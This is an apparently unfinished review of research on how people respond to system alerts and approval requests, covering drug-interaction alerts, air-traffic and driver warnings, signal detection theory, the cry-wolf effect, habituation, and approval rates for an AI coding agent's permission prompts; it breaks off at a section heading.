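# How people respond to alerts and escalations from AI systems: the effects of timing, frequency and stated importance

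## Alerts, escalations and how responses to them are measured

An alert is a message that a system sends, unprompted, to indicate that something may need a person's attention. Prescribing software, cockpit instruments, control rooms, web browsers and AI systems all produce alerts. In an escalation, the system hands a decision to a person instead of making it. One kind of escalation is the approval request, in which the system proposes an action and waits for a yes or no. Researchers in medicine, aviation and computer security have long studied how people respond to such messages and how frequency, accuracy, timing and stated importance affect the response. These studies need a way to tell good responses from bad ones, which counting clicks does not provide.

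### A dismissed warning and an approved command

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. An alert might appear when a doctor prescribes sumatriptan, a migraine drug, to a patient who already takes the antidepressant fluoxetine, because the combination raises the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity. The alert interrupts the order, and the doctor can either cancel the prescription or override the alert by picking a reason from a short list, such as "will monitor as recommended". Over three years, prescribers overrode 60.2% of 24,849 alerts.

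Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a developer's behalf. By its original default, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program stops before it runs a command or changes a file, and the developer must approve. Suppose it asks to run a command that discards unsaved changes to the code, and the developer clicks "approve". Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

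Both messages interrupt a person's work, and a careless person clicks whatever lets them continue, which is "override" for the doctor and "approve" for the developer. If acceptance means following the alert or granting the request, a careless doctor has a low acceptance rate and a careless developer a high one. Whether carelessness raises or lowers the acceptance rate therefore depends on the design of the screen. For the most dangerous drug pairs, the system in the Harvard practices did not allow overrides. Prescribers had to discontinue the interacting drug to proceed, so perfect acceptance of those alerts can't be used to assess anyone's judgement.

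Drug alerts also differ from requests to run a command in what they mean. A drug alert warns of danger, because the software has matched the prescription against a list of about 5,000 interaction rules. A request to run a command does not necessarily indicate danger, since in the original design the kind of action was enough to trigger it. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic notes, so most approvals are probably correct, and a high approval rate is only a reason to look more closely.

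### From noticing to returning to work

Responding to a message takes several steps, and the response can fail at any of them. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor set out such a sequence for computer security. She meant it as a checklist for designers, not a precise model of the mind, since people skip and repeat steps. In a simplified version, a person notices the message, understands it, judges it, acts on it and then returns to the interrupted work.

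Noticing a message means turning to it and staying with it long enough to take it in. Frequency affects noticing through habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Timing affects it because the person's main task competes for the same attention. Designers can use stated importance to decide how forcefully a message interrupts. Cranor describes a scale from passive messages, such as an icon that changes colour, to active ones that block the task until the person does something. People can miss passive messages entirely. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most users never looked for the lock icon that marks an encrypted web connection.

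Understanding a message includes knowing both what it means and what to do about it. A user may understand that a website is dangerous but not know how to avoid the danger.

The person then judges how to respond. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, treat this step as a decision under uncertainty with up to three options: do what the alert calls for, ignore it, or cross-check it against other information. Cross-checking takes time away from other tasks, so they expect people to skip it when an alert seems almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Sometimes there is nothing to check against, as with an icing alert in a cockpit. Past experience of false alerts affects this judgement, and so does stated importance, since a "critical" label implies that wrongly dismissing the alert would have serious consequences.

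A click in response to an alert doesn't show whether the person then did what they selected. In the Harvard practices, Slight and colleagues reviewed the charts for 121 overrides that they considered appropriate and for which the prescriber had selected "will monitor as recommended". Only 43 of the charts (35.5%) showed that the monitoring took place.

The last step, returning to work, is easy to leave out because its failures occur in other tasks and don't appear in a log of alerts and responses. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review of alarm research for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how this happens in air traffic control. Controllers have to remember what they intend to do, such as give an aircraft an instruction in a few minutes, and frequent interruptions from alarms that need no action can make them forget. Timing also affects this step,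 because work is easier to resume when it is interrupted at some moments than at others.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

The usual vocabulary for judgement under uncertainty comes from signal detection theory, which began with electronic signals and spread to psychology and medical diagnosis. When the danger is present, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. When the danger is absent, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. A nuisance alert is correct but calls for no action. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector set off by burnt toast, which people call a false alarm even though the detector correctly detected smoke.

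Errors occur because the evidence is ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In its simplified example, pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased eyes, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A clinic has to pick a threshold and treat any reading at or above it as suspect. Lowering the threshold from 30 to 20 catches more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, in which the two groups overlap less.

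The theory accordingly separates two properties of any detector, human or machine. Sensitivity is the ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, and the threshold is the amount of evidence that triggers a "yes". The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell the cases apart.

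Swets and colleagues also illustrate this trade-off with an example from breast cancer screening. If doctors follow up every woman whose estimated probability of cancer is above 5%, they might detect 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they might detect 95% and wrongly flag 50%. By the formula above, d′ is about 1.7 at the 5% threshold and 1.6 at the 2% threshold, so the doctors' skill has hardly changed. At the lower threshold, they detect 15 more of every hundred cancers but wrongly flag 30 more of every hundred healthy women.

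Whether that is a good bargain depends on the costs. Let p be the probability of danger in a given case, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Silence costs p × M on average and an alert costs (1 − p) × F, so an alert is the cheaper choice whenever

p > F / (F + M).

A 5% threshold makes sense if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 2% threshold if it is 49 times as bad. An undetected fire or engine fault usually does far more harm than an unnecessary check, so safety engineers tend to set thresholds low and accept the false alarms. But this calculation counts only the immediate harm of each false alarm, and people who have sat through many of them may answer the next true alarm late or not at all. When danger is rare, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts.

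### Responding to silence

People respond to an alerting system's silence as well as to its alerts. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called these responses reliance and compliance, a distinction that an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested. Compliance is acting when the system alerts, and reliance is staying at ease when it is silent. A nurse who goes to the bedside whenever the monitor sounds is complying, and one who leaves the patient unwatched between alarms is relying. A developer who pays no attention to the commands that an agent runs without asking is also relying.

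Relying on an aid's silence produces no response to record, so researchers have to measure reliance indirectly. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. For most of the students, an automated aid also watched the gauge and sounded an alert. A student who trusted the aid's silence could give the joystick full attention, so the researchers used tracking error before any alert as a measure of reliance. Students whose aid gave many false alarms tracked worse in these quiet periods than students with a perfect aid, presumably because they had started checking the gauge themselves. False alarms can therefore reduce reliance as well as compliance, even though the two are distinct.

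Compliance can be hard to measure because an alert may come after the person has already dealt with the danger. Ruskin and colleagues describe a study of air traffic records in which controllers often responded to a potential conflict before the alert went off. A controller who has already turned the aircraft has no reason to react to the alert, but a simple log could make it look as if the controller neglected it.

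### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

A high override rate in a hospital does not by itself show that doctors were wrong to override alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. Across the 23 studies in the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, but the share of overrides that researchers considered appropriate varied even more, from 29.4% to 100%.

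The override rate is a poor guide to the share of overrides that are appropriate. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which deals with alerts about drugs and kidney function, prescribers overrode a somewhat higher share of alerts (78.2%), but only 29.4% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. The override rate also doesn't show how much thought went into a dismissal. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors had to contact a pharmacist, hear the reasons against the drug combination and obtain a password before they could override an alert. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, slightly more than the Harvard prescribers, who only had to pick a reason from a list.

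If two reviewers each answer 100 approval requests, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 harmless, and each approves 90, their approval rates are the same even though one may have approved more of the dangerous requests.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 9 | 1 |
| Dangerous requests approved | 1 | 9 |
| Harmless requests approved | 89 | 81 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 1 | 9 |
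| **Approval rate** | **90%** | **90%** |
| Share of dangerous cases caught | 90% | 10% |
| Share of harmless cases let through | 99% | 90% |

Reviewer B rejects one in ten dangerous requests and one in ten harmless ones, as would someone who rejected a tenth of all requests at random. B's d′ is therefore zero, while A's is about 3.6. B also gets fewer answers right (82) than someone who approved everything would (90). A good measure has to include both of the bottom rows, because a reviewer could catch every dangerous request by rejecting everything, or avoid holding up any harmless one by approving everything.

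Filling in such a table requires knowing which cases were dangerous, and most field studies fill in only part of it. Slight and colleagues examined only overrides, from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and found that 68.2% of them were defensible. Nobody checked the alerts that doctors accepted, so the share of dangerous prescriptions they stopped is unknown. Experimenters can instead plant cases whose answer they know. Anthropic commissioned a study of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. This method directly measures the share of dangerous cases caught, but estimating skill also requires knowing how often the same people reject harmless commands.

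The same caution applies to "alert fatigue", the usual explanation for high override rates. Ruskin and colleagues define alarm fatigue as slower or rarer responses after exposure to too many alarms, which doesn't explain why the responses change. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. In overload, the person has too much information and too little time to sort the useful alerts from the rest. In desensitization, the person responds less to an alert as they get used to it. The remedy for overload is fewer uninformative alerts or a lighter workload, while the remedy for desensitization is to retire old alerts or change how they look. A hospital will therefore gain little from redesigning its warning boxes if its doctors are overloaded. Where the overrides are mostly correct, the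 doctors may not be fatigued at all, and the rule that triggers the alert needs fixing.

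## False alarms and the loss of trust in an alert

How many false alarms a person receives depends on the detector, its threshold and how rare the danger is. Rarity often matters most, and it is the only one a designer can't change. When most alerts turn out to be false, people notice, and many respond more slowly or stop responding. This depends on what else they can find out about the danger and how much time or effort a response takes.

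### Why most alerts about a rare danger are false

The positive predictive value (PPV) of an alert is the share of alerts that are true. It follows from three quantities: the base rate p, which is the share of all cases in which the danger is present, the hit rate H, and the false alarm rate A, which is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert. Dangerous cases that trigger an alert make up p × H of all cases, and harmless cases that trigger one make up (1 − p) × A. The PPV is the first group as a share of both:

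PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)A).

Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that one case in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless cases, which is 4,995. The recipient gets 5,090 alerts, of which 95 are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 2%.

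Someone who hears that a detector is right 95% of the time may expect 95% of its alerts to be true. That would hold only if half of all cases were dangerous.

| Base rate | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

Catching more of the dangerous cases would barely raise the PPV. Even with a perfect hit rate, it would be only 2.0% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. For half of the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A designer could reach that rate by raising the threshold. But if d′ stayed at 3.3, which is already very good, the hit rate would fall to about 58%, and only 37% of alerts would be true.

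*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this argument to cars. Cheap, reliable radar and good detection algorithms had made collision warnings practical, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of even a sensitive system's alarms would precede a collision. Experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings.

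An alert with a low PPV can still be useful. In the example, an alert raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 1.9%. The rule for setting a threshold also applies to the person who receives the alert, with the PPV in place of p, so responding is the better choice when the PPV exceeds F / (F + M). At 1.9%, responding is better when ignoring a real danger is more than about 53 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. A fire may well meet that condition, unlike a slightly late delivery.

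### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond more slowly or less often to alerts after experiencing false ones. It differs from habituation, which can weaken the response even to accurate alerts. The standard work on the effect is *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In his laboratory experiments, he threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and found that a second threat frightened them less.

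Later researchers measured people's actions rather than their fear. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues had participants perform a tracking task and respond to warnings that interrupted it. Bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and fast responses, so every response to a false warning reduced what participants could earn. When the PPV was high, participants responded quickly. At middle to low values, their response times split into a fast group and a slow group, and at the lowest values they were mostly slow. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, participants mostly responded quickly at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and shifted to slow responses at 0.25, the lowest value tested.

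Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were essentially optimal for the payoffs. Participants earned more money by finishing a bit of tracking before attending to a warning that was false three times out of four, so their delay was not a failure to pay attention. The slow responses seen in the cry-wolf effect more generally may also be a sensible reaction to bad alerts, in which case training people to be more vigilant will do little and the alerts need to improve. Responding slowly may also serve the operator's own interests but not safety, since an operator loses time on every false alarm and may never experience the accident the alarm is meant to prevent.

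### Matching responses to reliability

Many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, a pattern known as probability matching. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) interrupted 138 students during a primary task with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, while the other 10% responded in an all-or-none way. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the primary task changed response rates only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported the same pattern, though their participants tended to respond somewhat more often than strict matching would predict.

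Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they are true, usually gives worse results than picking one response and keeping to it. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and people can't tell which. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right 62.5% of the time, which is the chance of responding to a true alarm (0.75 × 0.75) plus the chance of ignoring a false one (0.25 × 0.25). If 25% of alarms are true, ignoring all of them is right 75% of the time and matching is again right 62.5% of the time.

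When misses and false alarms aren't equally bad, the best response can change, but matching is still a poor strategy. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the person should respond to every alarm when the PPV is above 1/11, or about 9%, and to none when it is below that. Responding to only some alarms helps only if the person has a way to tell true alarms from false ones.

Manzey and colleagues tested how people handle this in the first of their four experiments. They had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant, calculating and placing orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light meant that the system had classified a container as faulty. The student then had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass, and could not look inside. The alarm system always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The researchers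 varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, to create five groups with PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each student practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the exact numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. A right decision gained as many points as a wrong one lost, so the best strategy was to ignore every alarm when the PPV was below 0.5 and follow every alarm when it was above.

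In the second half of the experiment, students in the 0.1 group responded to about 16% of alarms, while those in the 0.7 and 0.9 groups responded to almost all. Up to a PPV of 0.5, average response rates nearly matched the PPV, but fewer than half of the students in those groups mixed their responses. Of the 35 students, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and not others, and three (one in each group) responded to every alarm. Even those who mixed their responses tended to respond more often than matching would predict, answering about two thirds of the alarms in the 0.5 group.

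Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to do nothing while an alarm was showing and settled on a compromise. The students who ignored alarms made fewer wrong decisions and had more time for the orders. Students in the groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed more orders than those in the other two groups. In this experiment, the full cry-wolf effect was therefore the rational response to a poor alarm, "albeit not with respect to safety", the researchers write.

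They draw two conclusions about real systems in which operators cannot check whether an alarm is true. If most alarms are true, people will respond to nearly all of them anyway, so the designer might as well automate the response. If most are false and a miss would be disastrous, operators should have binding orders to respond every time. Airlines already do this with the cockpit collision avoidance system.

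### When a person can check the alarm

The students largely stopped ignoring alarms once they could check the container themselves. In the second experiment, with 80 students, Manzey and colleagues added a button that opened an image of the heat distribution in the container. The image always showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not work on the orders.

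Students in the group with a PPV of 0.9 usually followed the alarm without checking. In the 0.1 group, students kept checking almost every time, even though nine checks in ten revealed a false alarm, and nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms. The researchers had expected the most checks at a PPV of 0.5, where the alarm was least informative, and few at either extreme. Their prediction was right only for the upper half of the range.

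A person who ignores an alarm with a PPV of 0.1 has the same 10% chance of error as a person who follows one with a PPV of 0.9, and the penalties for the two errors were equal. Students accepted that chance when the error would be an unnecessary rework, but took a loss to avoid it when the error would be a missed fault. The story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse than their penalty in points. Manzey and colleagues also consider a more general bias, in which people forgive themselves more easily for an error made by following an aid than for one made by ignoring it.

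Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms in the 0.1 group but only 82% in the 0.7 group, because students with less reliable alarms checked them, while those with more reliable alarms often trusted them without checking. Checking also reduced the number of orders students placed, to an average of about 61 in the three groups with the lowest PPVs, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

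The third experiment had 60 students check both temperature and pressure, which lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less, but the pattern across the groups stayed the same, and only three students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. A fourth experiment, with another 60 students, went back to the shorter check and added a third task, opening and closing valves in the right order to replace coolant. This change brought back the cry-wolf effect. Students in the 0.1 group ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%.

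| Share of alarms that were true | Most common response with no way to check | With an eight-second check | With the same check and a third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore | Check | Check |
| 50% | No clear majority | Check | Check |
| 70% | Follow | Check | Follow |
| 90% | Follow | Follow | Follow |

The operator's workload therefore mattered more than the length of the check. Bliss and Dunn had similarly found in 2000 that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect. The results on checking also agree with Bliss's later review of his own experiments, in which between 0% and 12% of participants responded to either all or none of the alarms when they could check them, compared with up to 52% when they could not.

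The experiments probably make checking look more useful than it usually is, because the image of the container settled the question every time, whereas a second blood test or checking a log file often leaves doubt. Responding also took only a single click. Sending a repair crew or evacuating a building takes far more effort, so people outside the laboratory may follow alarms less readily than these students did.

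### Do false alarms make people distrust silence?

Silence also has a predictive value, which is the share of silent cases in which there is no danger. In the example with 5,090 alerts, the detector stays silent in 94,910 cases and is wrong in only five of them. Someone who has learned to disbelieve its alerts would still be right to relax when it is silent. Meyer therefore proposed that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, the tendency to act on an alert, while misses mainly reduce reliance, the tendency to assume that silence means safety.

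Misses appear to have the effect he predicted. In the joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues, an aid that missed failures but never gave a false alarm appeared to reduce only reliance among the students who used it. The aid that gave false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, and it harmed overall performance more.

Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, students in the three groups with the most reliable green lights hardly ever intervened when the light was green, although the share of false alarms in those groups ranged from 50% to 90%. Misses had a much stronger effect. When students could check, lowering the predictive value of a green light from 0.98 to 0.93 raised the share of green lights they checked from almost none to about 40%. With the third task, the same drop raised it to only about 9%.

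These results are weaker evidence for independence than they seem. Changing the base rate moves the two predictive values in opposite directions, so the students with the most false alarms also had the most reliable silences. Because the researchers had shown them the numbers, these students had good reason to keep relying on silence. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to settle the question.

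A later experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer suggests that the effect of these errors depends on perceived risk. They varied how risky the situation seemed and whether the system tended towards false alarms or misses. When the risk was high, people re-checked after both alarms and silences if the system was prone to false alarms, but re-checked frequently only after silences if it was prone to misses. False alarms may reduce trust in both alarms and silences because each one is a visible mistake, which people take as a sign that the whole system is poor. A miss gives people little reason to doubt an alarm that does sound.

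Whether false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance affects where to set the alert threshold. If they reduced only compliance, a designer could accept many of them, because people could still concentrate on other work while the system was silent. If they also reduce reliance, people lose that benefit. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites a 1985 result by Sorkin and Woods that a person and an automated aid may do better together than the person alone only when the aid's false alarm rate is fairly low. The best threshold for a detector working alone can therefore be too low for one that works with a person.

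### Controllers who kept responding

The cry-wolf effect seems likely to be common and dangerous in air traffic control. Conflict alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close together, and many of these alerts are false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues note in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009) that the cry-wolf effect has been partly blamed for some aircraft collisions.

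In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, the same group examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts from five facilities to see which alerts were true and whether, and how soon, an aircraft then changed course. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones, respond to them later or let more aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

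Controllers watch the traffic on a radar display all the time. Like the students who could check a container, they can check for themselves, but they have often done so before the alert comes. An alert therefore adds little to what they know, and a false one does little to reduce their trust because they don't depend on alerts.

The false alert rate was also not that high compared with those in laboratory studies. If 47% of alerts are false, the PPV is 0.53, and Getty and colleagues still saw mostly quick responses at 0.39. The finding therefore doesn't tell us what controllers would do if almost every alert were false, as they are for some controllers. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a system in West African upper airspace, covering 11 months, and judged 313 to be false.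 Comparing five facilities also makes it hard to isolate the effect of false alerts, since the facilities may differ in traffic, staffing and training too.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, found that controllers at en route, approach and tower facilities did not respond to most alerts. Many of those alerts were very brief, so the low response rate is not by itself evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

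### False alarms with a visible cause

Two systems with the same PPV can have opposite effects on people. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator for about 27 minutes. Each driver met 17 events. Five required braking or steering to avoid a crash, and the other 12 were routine, such as a car ahead slowing gently to turn right.

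One group had no warning system, and another had an accurate system that warned only of the five dangerous events. Two other groups received 17 warnings each, and only the five for the dangerous events (29%) were useful. In one of these groups, the other 12 warnings came with the routine events, so the driver could see what had triggered them. Lees and Lee call these unnecessary alarms, a kind of nuisance alert. In the other group, the 12 extra warnings came 100 metres before or after a routine event and seemed random.

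In four of the five dangerous events, the danger developed slowly enough for drivers to watch it. In these events, as expected, drivers with the random false alarms slowed down less and swerved more often than drivers with the accurate system. Drivers with the understandable alarms braked more often than any other group. They rated their trust in the system at 3.8 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for the one with random alarms. In the fifth event, a parked car suddenly pulled out, and the kind of system made no detectable difference.

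A theory that sorts every alert into one of four categories can't explain this result, because it counts both kinds of extra warning as false alarms. Lees and Lee argue that people also consider whether they can predict the system. When a warning is about a car that is slowing down, drivers learn what the sensor responds to and that it works, even if they already had the situation under control, whereas from a random warning they learn only that the system makes mistakes. Lees and Lee conclude that designers should put more effort into removing random false alarms than unnecessary ones.

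The experiment does not show that unnecessary alarms are harmless. The drivers had less than half an hour with them, and Lees and Lee warn that drivers may find them annoying with longer use. In an earlier field test, drivers received only about one warning per 100 miles. The experiment was also small, with 16 drivers in each group. Extra braking is useful only when it prevents harm, but drivers with the understandable alarms also braked more during the routine events. The experiment could not show whether they had become better at spotting danger or just more willing to brake at anything.

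Even unreliable warnings helped distracted drivers react sooner in some dangerous events. Half of the drivers in each group had to search through lists on a touchscreen as they drove. Among them, those whose system gave random false alarms still took their foot off the accelerator sooner in the slower dangerous events than those with no warning system. However, collisions were rare with or without a warning system.

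People can also keep responding to bad warnings because the warnings are hard to ignore. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but until the end of the experiment they kept responding to warnings that carried no information. This tendency was strongest when the warning was built into the display they had to judge. A high response rate may therefore reflect the layout of the screen rather than trust.

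### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals use predictive models to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. The best-known evaluation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021), tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic has since revised the model, so the evaluation is now mainly of historical interest.

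Sepsis developed in about 7% of the stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without. The formula above gives a PPV of 12%, the figure Wong and colleagues report. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Unlike the detector in the worked example, this model had a low PPV partly because it was poor at telling stays with sepsis from stays without it. Given one of each, it scored the stay with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For half of its alerts to be true without catching fewer cases, its false alarm rate would have had to fall from 17% to about 2%.

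The absence of an alert was not very informative either. Its predictive value was 95%, but 93% of all stays involved no sepsis, so the absence of an alert lowered a patient's estimated risk only from about 7% to about 5%. That gave doctors little reason to relax when the model did not raise an alert.

Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy, not how staff responded to it, so their results don't demonstrate a cry-wolf effect. The plant experiments still give some idea of what to expect, because the model's PPV of 12% is close to the 10% in the group where one alarm in ten was true. Students in that group checked nearly every alarm when they had time and ignored most of them when they were busy. Hospital staff have much more at stake and may keep checking for longer. But they are often busy, and they can't check for sepsis as quickly as the students could check an alarm, which took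 eight seconds at most and only required pressing a button.

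## Repetition and habituation

Habituation, unlike distrust, can weaken people's responses to an alert that has never been wrong. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from 1970, in which the brain forms a mental model of a stimulus on first exposure. The brain automatically compares later stimuli with this model and suppresses the response when they match. A stimulus that doesn't match attracts attention again.

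Distrust and habituation can produce the same fall in responses, but they need different fixes. If a hospital improves the rule behind an alert so that most of its alerts are true, but doesn't change the alert box, doctors who distrusted the alert should gradually start responding again as they notice the improvement, but those who had habituated to it should respond no more than before, because the box still looks like the one they stopped noticing.

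| Change | If distrust caused the fall | If habituation caused the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy, same display | Responses recover as people notice | Responses stay low |
| New display, same accuracy | Responses stay low, or rise only briefly | Responses recover |
| A break from the alert | Little change | Responses partly recover |

Habituation can prolong people's distrust of an alert after it has improved, because those who no longer read it are slow to notice the improvement.

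### Reminders and drug alerts in primary care

Ancker and colleagues looked for signs of overload and desensitization, their term for habituation to an alert, in the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners. All worked in family practice at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the software showed them about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over 430,803 patient visits. The reminders recommended care such as a vaccine or cancer screening, and usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. The drug alerts warned of interactions and allergies.

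If overload was the problem, clinicians with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts should have accepted a smaller share of their alerts. The researchers measured the amount of work by patients and visits per year, and complexity mainly by alerts per visit and the number of other illnesses patients had. They could not check over a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. If desensitization was the problem, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder less often after its first months.

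Clinicians' workload made no detectable difference to whether they accepted reminders. But they were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, while the others accepted 26.7%. Clinicians whose patients had more illnesses also accepted fewer reminders, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

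Drug alerts followed a different pattern, partly because clinicians accepted almost none of them.

| | Reminders | Drug alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | About 20% | Under 1% |
| Acceptance with one more reminder per visit | 30% lower | 49% higher |
| Acceptance with five points more repeats | 10% lower | 16% lower (not significant) |
| Nurse practitioners compared with doctors | No clear difference | 4.6 times as likely to accept |
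| Repeats overridden after overriding the first | 87.9% | 99.9% |
| Repeats overridden after accepting the first | 51.9% | 58.4% |

Repeats had no clear effect on acceptance of drug alerts, but this is weak evidence of no effect because acceptance was already below 1% and had little room to fall. Clinicians who received more reminders had higher acceptance of drug alerts, which is harder to explain by overload. Those who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, and Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured cause, such as patients who take many drugs.

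The 99.9% figure could mean that doctors have stopped reading the alerts, but careful doctors could produce it too. A doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has no reason to decide differently at each renewal.

To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six newly launched reminders and the monthly responses of 46 clinicians. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, probably because patients seen late in the flu season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

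Ancker and colleagues conclude that their data don't support desensitization, but six reminders are a weak test. These clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders in a typical year and may have habituated to the format before any of the six appeared. The researchers acknowledge that this exposure could have hidden further effects of either kind. Habituation can also spread from one type of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and one with brain imaging, found that habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. This may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different action to answer them, reduced the carry-over.

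The link between repeats and low acceptance could also arise because low acceptance causes repeats. If a reminder comes back at the next visit because nobody acted on it, clinicians who ignore reminders will receive more repeats. Clinicians who receive many reminders per visit may also have sicker patients, and an average illness count for each clinician can only partly correct for that. Because the study compared clinicians with one another, it can't show that any of them would accept more reminders if the software sent fewer repeats. An experiment that turned off repeats for a random half of the clinicians could test this. Nobody judged whether the overrides were appropriate either, so accepting some of the overridden reminders may not have helped the patient. A review of the clinicians' charts could assess which overrides were appropriate.

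### One alert over 36 weeks

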